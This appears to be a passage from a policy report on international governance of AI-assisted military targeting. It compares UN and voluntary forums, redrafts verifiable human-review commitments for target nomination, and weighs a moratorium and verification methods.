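The General Assembly also votes on autonomous weapons, in resolutions that are easily confused with those on military AI. Austria leads the weapons resolutions, while the Netherlands and South Korea lead those on military AI. In October 2026 the weapons resolution won the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. By the group's count, the First Committee vote a year earlier was 156 in favour and 5 against, with 8 abstentions.

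Those 163 votes are not evidence of support for rules on decision support. The 2025 version urged the CCW's parties to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations" and did not create a new process.

States also vote differently on the two subjects. When the full Assembly voted in December 2025, China, Poland and Türkiye supported resolution 80/58 on military AI but abstained on the resolution on autonomous weapons. Poland and Türkiye had co-sponsored resolution 80/58. China's abstention is surprising because it publicly favours a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. A diplomat looking for partners on decision support should therefore start with the countries that supported resolution 80/58.

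### Whether a new group should decide by consensus

If states create a working group, they will have to choose its decision rule. Just Security suggests that requiring consensus could make the United States and Russia more willing to take part, because each could block any outcome it disliked. A text that both accepted would also apply to two of the world's most powerful militaries.

The American record gives little reason to expect a consensus rule to bring the United States into talks soon. The Disarmament Commission already decides by consensus, so the United States could have blocked any recommendation there, yet it opposed even putting the subject on the agenda. Russia may attend under any rule, if only to defend its interests, a prediction also made in Just Security. Supporters of a consensus rule could therefore give every state a veto and get little in return. A reasonable compromise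 would be to seek consensus first and allow a vote if that fails.

Voting also has a serious drawback, because states could ignore a text adopted over their objections. Israel and the United States, whose reported practices have caused much of the concern about AI-assisted targeting, both voted against resolution 80/58.

Such a text could still influence the countries that buy from them or fight alongside them. Poland, one of the resolution's co-sponsors, is buying Maven. If a UN working group recommended that reviewers always see how old a system's data is, Poland could ask the supplier for that feature even if the United States stayed out of the talks. Britain, another co-sponsor, could raise the same point when planning joint operations. This influence would be indirect and might be weak, but it wouldn't depend on American consent.

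The Assembly can also make specific demands. On the day it adopted resolution 80/58, it also adopted a text demanding that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems, including those with AI. Klare reported that Russia and the United States had opposed both resolutions in the First Committee. Majority voting lets the Assembly adopt clear language, but the states that most need to change their conduct may reject it.

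A new process would take time to become useful. Its members would first have to agree whether to cover all decision support or only high-risk uses, and Blanchard and Bruun expect that they would need new research on subjects the weapons talks have neglected, such as data collection and human rights. Location would also matter. Most of the diplomats who know the subject are in Geneva, but some UN members have no mission there, while all have one in New York.

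### Relying on broader agreements

States could instead leave decision support unmentioned and expect general commitments on military AI to cover it. Blanchard and Bruun see flexibility as the advantage, since states can discuss many uses of AI without negotiating over categories. But the results tend to be too general to reduce the particular risks of target nomination.

The REAIM summits mostly work this way. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in 2023, and that summit also set up an independent commission to advise governments. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in 2024. The Just Security podcast lists its themes as AI's implications for peace and security, its responsible application, and its future governance. Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026, five months later than planned.

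Each government at a summit decides for itself whether to endorse the outcome, so no state can block the others. Companies and military officers also attend, which helps when states are discussing what a supplier can build or what a headquarters can manage.

But few states may be willing to sign. Only 35 of the 80 states at A Coruña signed its recommendations, according to Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Russia has not been invited since its invasion of Ukraine, and in June it called the process "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions. Other states can hardly treat a voluntary text as a global standard when fewer than half of the participants signed it. The signatories can still use it, for example as a basis for comparing their testing methods.

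In June, Kenya announced that it would host a fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027, although many observers had expected A Coruña to be the last. Just Security suggests that the organisers could use the summit to give countries in the Global South better access to the companies developing the technology. They could also hold a session only on target nomination, with officers and suppliers present. That would make REAIM a small dedicated process of the kind Blanchard and Bruun describe, and it could happen before the First Committee meets again.

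The United States once had a broad agreement of its own, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Britain, Japan, Australia, Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic were among the states that joined when the United States released an updated version in November 2023. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, described the declaration as a "blueprint for a growing consensus", but not a binding treaty or a detailed framework for regulation.

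The process had gained considerable support among like-minded states before the United States suspended its involvement. The suspension does not cancel the other states' commitments, and a parliament can still ask its own defence ministry whether it follows the principles. But without American leadership, the declaration is a poor forum for new proposals. It remains useful in bilateral talks, where diplomats can remind American officials of commitments their own country drafted.

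### The forums compared

| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | Room for decision support | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW expert group | The 128 parties decide; other states and organisations may attend | Consensus | Very little, unless the parties widen the mandate | A draft instrument by 2028, binding or not |
| General Assembly and its First Committee | All UN members | Vote | Yes, as part of military AI | Recommendations, and a mandate for a working group or treaty talks |
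| UN Disarmament Commission | All UN members | Consensus | Only if the United States drops its objection | Recommendations |
| REAIM summits | Governments (not Russia), companies, researchers and civil society | Each government chooses whether to endorse | Yes, if the organisers include it | Voluntary documents |
| Political Declaration | States that have endorsed it | Each state chooses whether to endorse | In general terms | Voluntary principles, with American work suspended |

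It is hard to get wide membership, a firm text and legal force in one forum. The CCW could produce a binding protocol, but only if the states most opposed to one agreed, and it would bind only the states that ratified it. The General Assembly can act without the opposing states' agreement, but its resolutions on such matters are recommendations. REAIM can work faster and in more detail, but with fewer governments.

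Suppose, for example, that a government wants other armies to accept that a rejected target may return to the list only with new evidence. In the CCW expert group, another delegation could reply that a target list is not a weapon, and the discussion might end there. In an Assembly working group, 150 states might support the proposal as a recommendation, but several of the armies that use such lists most might reject it. At a REAIM summit, 35 governments might endorse it, and an officer and a software supplier could explain how to build the rule into a database. The government might do best to develop the idea in Nairobi and then take the tested version to the First Committee.

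The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is still a sensible forum for negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons until 2028, because the work there is well advanced and most states have preferred to keep it there. Supporters of a treaty should prepare an alternative now, or the states that dislike one will have no reason to compromise. Supporters could move the negotiations to the General Assembly or outside the UN, as states did for the treaties against anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those treaties, so this would probably produce a stronger text that important states don't join.

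An Assembly working group is the better forum for an international standard on target nomination, provided that its mandate names targeting. A general mandate on responsible military AI would be easier to pass because almost every state could support it, but the group might then spend its first two years on definitions and confidence-building. Naming targeting from the start will lose some votes, but 167 states voted in favour last time, so the proposal can lose a few and still pass.

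Voluntary forums suit the aim of **better testing, purchasing and training** because governments can exchange practices without first agreeing on law. REAIM, one such forum, also includes suppliers. In June the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva, which is meant to be a permanent centre for research and training. It cannot negotiate for governments, but it could help a small defence ministry work out what to ask a supplier.

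A few states that buy the same system or plan operations together could agree on commitments within a year or so by writing their own declaration and inviting others to join later. The group could agree on minimum review standards because its members know what their systems can do. But other states would have no say in the text, a complaint Russia already makes about REAIM.

### Duplicate and conflicting rules

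Using several forums makes it harder for states with few diplomats to take part. Diplomats already have to follow UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space, and even large delegations struggle to take part properly. A ministry with two disarmament officials cannot attend every meeting. If other states settle the details of target nomination at a summit it could not attend, they may later invite it to sign a finished text. States told Guterres that initiatives outside the UN, though useful, risk fragmenting the effort and undermining more inclusive talks.

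Duplication mostly wastes time, but conflicting rules are worse because an army could choose whichever rule is more convenient. Blanchard and Bruun warn of this because autonomous weapons and decision support overlap in practice, as in a Patriot battery, which has manual and automatic modes. Suppose a UN working group requires that operators of decision support have enough time to check the evidence, while a CCW text on autonomous weapons requires only limits on area and target type. A commander who finds the review time inconvenient could switch the battery to automatic and fall under the looser rule, so the two texts together would make the more autonomous mode easier to use.

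A system that is hard to classify could also escape both sets of rules, because delegates in each forum can say that it belongs in the other. A state that wants no rules could use this argument in both forums.

One comprehensive forum would avoid these problems. According to Just Security, a working group open to all states could become the main forum, though everything is unlikely ever to fit in one place. Merging the talks now would also put the CCW's work at risk just as the parties have agreed to draft a text. Keeping two processes and connecting them seems better. Each text could specify that it does not weaken stricter duties in the other, and that changing a system's setting never lowers the standard of human involvement. The groups could exchange drafts and experts, as Blanchard and Bruun also recommend.

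This is easier because some of the same governments are active in several forums. The Netherlands worked with South Korea on REAIM and the military AI resolution, and also chaired the expert group during its 2024–26 mandate. A Dutch or South Korean diplomat can notice when two drafts use "human judgement" in different senses. Russia may see this overlap as further evidence that a small group is running everything, so it would help if Kenya, Brazil or another country outside that group led part of the work.

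## Writing commitments that can be checked

Once a government has chosen a forum, it has to propose wording. Diplomats like to reuse language that other states have already accepted, and several texts describe the human role in the use of force. Most of these texts would let Major Lind's army carry on as before. To see why, a drafter can ask which decision a text covers, who must make it, what that person must know, whether they can refuse, what goes on record, and who checks.

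### The wording now in use

The most detailed text is the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department first issued the directive in 2012. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the 2023 version added a flowchart for officials and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits on developing such weapons.

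Some of the directive's duties are easy to check. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces field it. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised ones that defend bases against incoming attacks. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets requires a new approval. The operator's display must be readily understandable, and there must be clear procedures for switching functions off.

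But these officials approve types of weapon rather than individual attacks. The directive also excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so on a plain reading it does not cover a program that only ranks buildings for an officer. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that treating the software chain behind a strike as a weapon system would require a new definition.

There is also no agreed definition of "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how forces use the weapon. That is a fair point, but a text could still require commanders to record which level they chose and why.

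The 2023 version may be out of date. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. The deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the department met it, so anyone quoting the directive should first check for a newer version.

The table compares the directive with the main international texts. It leaves out General Assembly resolution 80/58, which called a meeting and set no rules for approving a target.

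| Text | Decision covered | Who makes it | What they must know | Can they refuse? | Record and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Use of force with autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Commanders and operators | The system's status, and which actions are theirs | Operators can switch functions off | Test data and approvals; the department checks itself |
| CCW expert group's working phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control" | Use of lethal autonomous weapons | A human, in a role that depends on context | Depends on context | Depends on context | Audit trails have wide support; each state checks itself |
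| REAIM documents | Military AI in general | Humans, within a clear chain of command | What their training covers | Not specified | Each state checks itself |
| Political Declaration | Military AI in general, with senior oversight of high-consequence uses | Trained personnel | The system's abilities and limits, and the risk of automation bias | Forces can switch a system off | Documentation that the state's own defence staff can audit |
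| Red Cross (ICRC) recommendations | Whether an attack is lawful | The people who plan or decide on it | Other reasonably available intelligence | Implied, since they may not rely on the output alone | No outside inspector |

The Red Cross wording fits Lind's decision best, but it is not binding. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) criticizes the voluntary texts for using "high-level and abstract language of 'responsibility'", which may obscure duties that states already have. Under every text in the table, the state that carried out the attack also checks whether its people decided properly.

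In June 2026 a US Senate committee approved firmer language in its draft of the annual defence bill, which keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds duties. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to let operators intervene or stop them, and keep records of "target selection data and logic". The department would also have to track failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in an incident repository. The draft is not law, and how far these duties would reach software like Maven depends on which systems the final bill covers.

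The same draft shows how a strict rule can leave out earlier steps in a decision. It would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". But the committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, so software could still help choose which city or base a president considers striking.

### Redrafting one sentence

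Consider the sentence "humans remain responsible for decisions to use force". The document from the 2024 REAIM summit contains similar wording, and nearly every state can accept it. It is worth keeping, because it makes it harder for a government to blame the software. But an inspector could never catch a state breaking it, since it does not require anyone to do anything in particular. A first attempt at specific duties might read:

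1. A named officer approves every target.
2. No reviewer handles more than 40 cases a day.
3. Reviewers consult evidence independent of the system.
4. The armed forces test reviewers every year with planted errors.
5. The armed forces log every decision and retain the logs.
6. The armed forces review any civilian harm that AI causes.

An army could obey all six commitments and change almost nothing. Suppose its software nominates 600 buildings a day and it has five reviewers. The cap allows them 200 cases, so the army puts three neighbouring buildings in each case. Captain Sorel, one of the reviewers, still has four minutes per building in an eight-hour shift. Her name is on every approval, but when she rejects a building, the weapons staff keep treating it as a target because it is still in their database. The evidence she receives as independent comes from a second program that reads the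 same phone records.

In the yearly test, Sorel has to spot eight out of ten planted errors, one of which is a command post in the middle of a lake. She can retake it if she fails. The log contains her name and the time, and the army deletes it after thirty days. Then a strike kills eleven people in a clinic. A military lawyer concludes that Sorel, not AI, caused the harm by approving the target, and the army has nothing to review.

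A second draft could close these gaps:

1. **Approval.** A named officer who has seen the evidence decides on each building or person separately. A rejection removes the target from every list that weapons staff use, and only new evidence can bring it back.
2. **Workload.** Each building or person counts as one case. The armed forces calculate the daily cap from the time a full check takes in trials, and report both figures to parliament.
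3. **Evidence.** The officer examines at least one item that the system did not use and that has a different original source. The log gives the item's date. If there is no such item, the case waits or goes to a more senior officer, who must give written reasons for any approval.
4. **Tests.** People from outside the unit plant at least 100 errors a year among sound cases, without warning and at the normal pace. They include mistakes from real operations and make sure that no planted target can reach the weapons staff. Every result counts. If reviewers catch less than an agreed share, the unit stops using nominations until they pass another full test.
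5. **Logs.** The log stores what the officer saw, the software version, the age of the data, the decision, and whether the weapons staff received it. The armed forces keep it for ten years and give investigators and prosecutors access.
6. **Harm.** If an attack harms civilians and software helped to nominate or assess the target, someone outside the chain of command investigates, whoever made the mistake. A credible report from a hospital or aid group is enough to start an investigation. The government publishes the findings within a year, leaving out only details that would endanger people or operations.

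The workload rule would probably meet the most resistance. If a full check takes 12 minutes and reviewers spend six hours of each shift on checks, each reviewer can check 30 buildings a day, and five can check 150. To check 600 buildings a day, the army would need fifteen more reviewers. Without them, 450 buildings would have to wait.

A state could evade this cap by running a lax trial in which a "full check" takes three minutes. The planted errors guard against this, because reviewers who get only three minutes will probably miss more of them. A delegation that gives up the tests in a compromise also weakens the cap.

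The number of planted errors matters because small tests are easy to pass by luck. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors on average has about a one-in-six chance of catching at least eight out of ten. With four attempts, the chance of passing at least once is about 52 per cent. The same reviewer would almost never catch at least 80 out of 100. The second draft therefore requires a large test and counts every result. Spreading the 100 errors over a year also makes it harder for the unit to prepare.

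The logging rule goes further than the Senate committee's draft by also covering what the user sees on screen. Records of the software's data and logic can help explain why it proposed a building, but an investigator also has to know what Sorel saw. If the software put a warning about a clinic on a page she never had time to open, its records would include the warning but not show that she missed it.

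Any such text needs exceptions for cases such as incoming missiles, when officers can only set limits beforehand. Human Rights Watch suggests that an army that creates time pressure by choosing a faster AI-enabled method can't use that pressure to excuse the precautions it skipped. Drafters could use this principle to keep the exceptions narrow, by limiting them to urgency that the enemy creates. They would then cover an army under fire, but not one that wanted to strike a thousand fixed buildings on the first day of a war.

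Groups of targets are harder to write rules for. The American directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security describes a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the directive does not make clear whether the swarm may attack them individually. A text could provide that an approval lapses once the group no longer looks or behaves as it did when the officer approved it. The army would miss some real tanks under this rule, but the rule would also stop the swarm from pursuing targets into a village under an old approval.

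Few states would accept all of this at once. The exact numbers are the easiest part to give up, because a state can set its own cap and pass mark as long as it publishes how it chose them. Giving up the rule that a rejection takes effect would be a mistake. The rule takes little time to follow, and without it the other duties would mostly document attacks on targets that someone had already rejected.

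### The call for a moratorium

Human Rights Watch does not want armies to keep using these tools while diplomats negotiate. Together with Stop Killer Robots, it called in June 2026 for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". It also wants states to reveal at once what part AI plays in their use of force. The moratorium would last until states

- keep unreliable data, and data that someone gathered in breach of human rights, out of systems that contribute to the use of force;
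- keep all systems in military operations under meaningful human control, at a speed and scale that their users can mentally cope with;
- ensure that people make informed and deliberate decisions about life and death, and that nobody automates those decisions in practice; and
- require all systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and are open about their uses and effects.

The argument is mainly about testing. Engineers cannot fully verify software that has learned from data, so they depend on simulations and trials, which reveal only some of the ways it can fail. Armies are adopting this software faster than they can run even these tests, and Human Rights Watch says the battlefield has become a testing ground. An attacker who cannot foresee what a system will do lacks information that the law of war requires, and withdrawing the system later does not help the people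 it has already harmed.

The wording has some of the same weaknesses as the texts it criticises. If "the basis" means the only basis, the IDF and the US military can say they already comply, because their analysts also use other intelligence. If it means any contribution, the moratorium would stop planners from using AI to spot a clinic next to a target. The conditions for lifting the moratorium also don't specify what test results are required or who judges whether states have met them. States that dislike the moratorium could declare the conditions met after a month, while campaigners could reasonably say in ten years that no system was explainable enough. Duties like those in the second draft could supply the missing measurements. For example, the moratorium could end for one type of target after an army publishes its tests.

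One objection to a moratorium is that it could lead to more civilian deaths, because AI may reduce harm. The White House memorandum describes AI as a way to "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians".

Supporters of a moratorium have good answers to part of this. An exception could let armies keep using tools that only find protected sites or people at risk. The governments that claim a benefit have not published the data they hold that could prove it. A lower error rate also does not guarantee fewer deaths. If an army makes 100 attacks and 10 per cent hit the wrong building, there are 10 such mistakes. If software halves the error rate but lets the army make 300 attacks, there are 15.

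Even with these answers, a pause may endanger civilians in a country that is defending itself, if nomination software helps that country find the guns shelling its cities. The pause also has no end date.

The other reply is that nobody could verify a ban. An army can copy software in minutes and run it on a secret network. An inspector who took apart a system with manual and automatic modes, such as the Patriot, would learn what it can do but not who makes the decision. States that obeyed a ban might therefore fall behind states that cheated.

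This is a serious objection, but it applies just as much to most alternatives. Outsiders cannot watch a commander weigh civilian deaths against military advantage either, and states still accept a rule about it. In one respect, a ban is easier to check than a duty to review nominations properly. A contract for nomination software, a training course on it or a soldier's account of using it would be evidence that the ban had been breached. Under a duty of proper review, buying the software, training soldiers on it and using it are all legal, so an outsider has to show that the review was poor.

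The advantage is smaller for a platform like Maven, which has many other uses. The army could say it had switched off the nomination function, and the contract would not prove otherwise.

A general moratorium is unlikely to win over the armies that matter most here. The White House memorandum, for instance, orders agencies to accelerate their use of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers". A narrower pause, covering only software that nominates people as targets, would have a better chance with other states. Armies could keep the tools they use against guns and radars, but not software that can put someone on a target list because of a resemblance between phone records. An army could end the pause for itself by publishing its test method and results and letting an outside body examine them.

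### What outsiders can check

Arms inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot measure how carefully people think, and the outcome of an attack does not reveal it either. Inspectors who visit a targeting cell will see only how reviewers behave while being observed.

Human Rights Watch gives several reasons why AI makes commitments harder to check. There may be no readable explanation of how the model reached an output, and nobody may have recorded what data went into it. Errors can arise from the way sensors, classifiers and displays work together. Armies classify the details, suppliers protect them as trade secrets, and busy staff may not write them down. The army under suspicion also owns the logs that outsiders could use to check its conduct.

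Outsiders often don't know which systems an army has reviewed. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon stayed quiet about its reviews of these weapons after the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service has written that US policy does not prohibit such weapons and that the country is not known to have any in its inventory. Much less is public about a display setting on a targeting program than about these weapons, which need approval from senior officials.

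Published policies are still useful because people can check them for gaps. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations, and asked the department to limit its use of waivers. The president's memorandum orders a yearly review, which will give outsiders a regular chance to compare versions. But it also provides for a classified annex, so the public rules may not be the whole policy.

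**Test methods** are easier to share than test results. An army can publish how many errors it plants in a test, who chooses them and what the pass mark is without revealing which buildings its software misidentifies. Human Rights Watch wants states to develop common good practices for testing, legal reviews, auditing and the review of past operations. The White House memorandum orders American agencies to write standard test methods within 120 days and allows publication "where appropriate". If other governments adopted similar methods, a claim that reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors would mean roughly the same thing in each country.

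Investigators can establish after an attack what a careful check would have found. At Minab, satellite images were enough to establish this, though they did not show what the officers had on their screens. Once investigators have proved that the information was available, the government has to explain why nobody used it. A state that refuses to explain has not admitted a crime, but other governments can consider the refusal when they decide whether to sell it weapons.

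Parliaments can demand more than the public can, because some of their members are allowed to read secret documents. The Senate bill would require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But the office that would do much of the testing would lose two-thirds of its funding under the Pentagon's budget request, the Arms Control Association reports.

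A few yearly totals can expose a false claim. Suppose a defence ministry tells parliament that its ten reviewers examined 100,000 nominations last year and spent an average of 15 minutes on each. That would take 25,000 hours, but ten people who each work 1,800 hours a year have only 18,000 between them, so at least one of the figures is wrong. A member of parliament can work this out without seeing any of the targets. Totals for rejections, planted errors and harm investigations would allow further checks, and the ministry could publish them after a delay if it feared helping an enemy.

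Suppliers are less likely to act as a check. They may know how an army has configured their software, but under the White House memorandum, American agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially change a system on which forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from losing a tool in battle, but it also means a supplier who learns of misuse can do little except complain or end the business relationship.

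Allies have better access than most outsiders, particularly if they use the same software or strike targets that a partner has nominated. Before accepting such a target, an army could ask for the outside evidence, its date and the name of the officer who approved the target. Partners could also run each other's planted-error tests, which would make it harder for a unit to choose easy tests. But allies depend on each other for intelligence and weapons, so they may keep quiet about what they find. Some may prefer not to look, because clear evidence of careless targeting would make it harder to keep supplying bombs.
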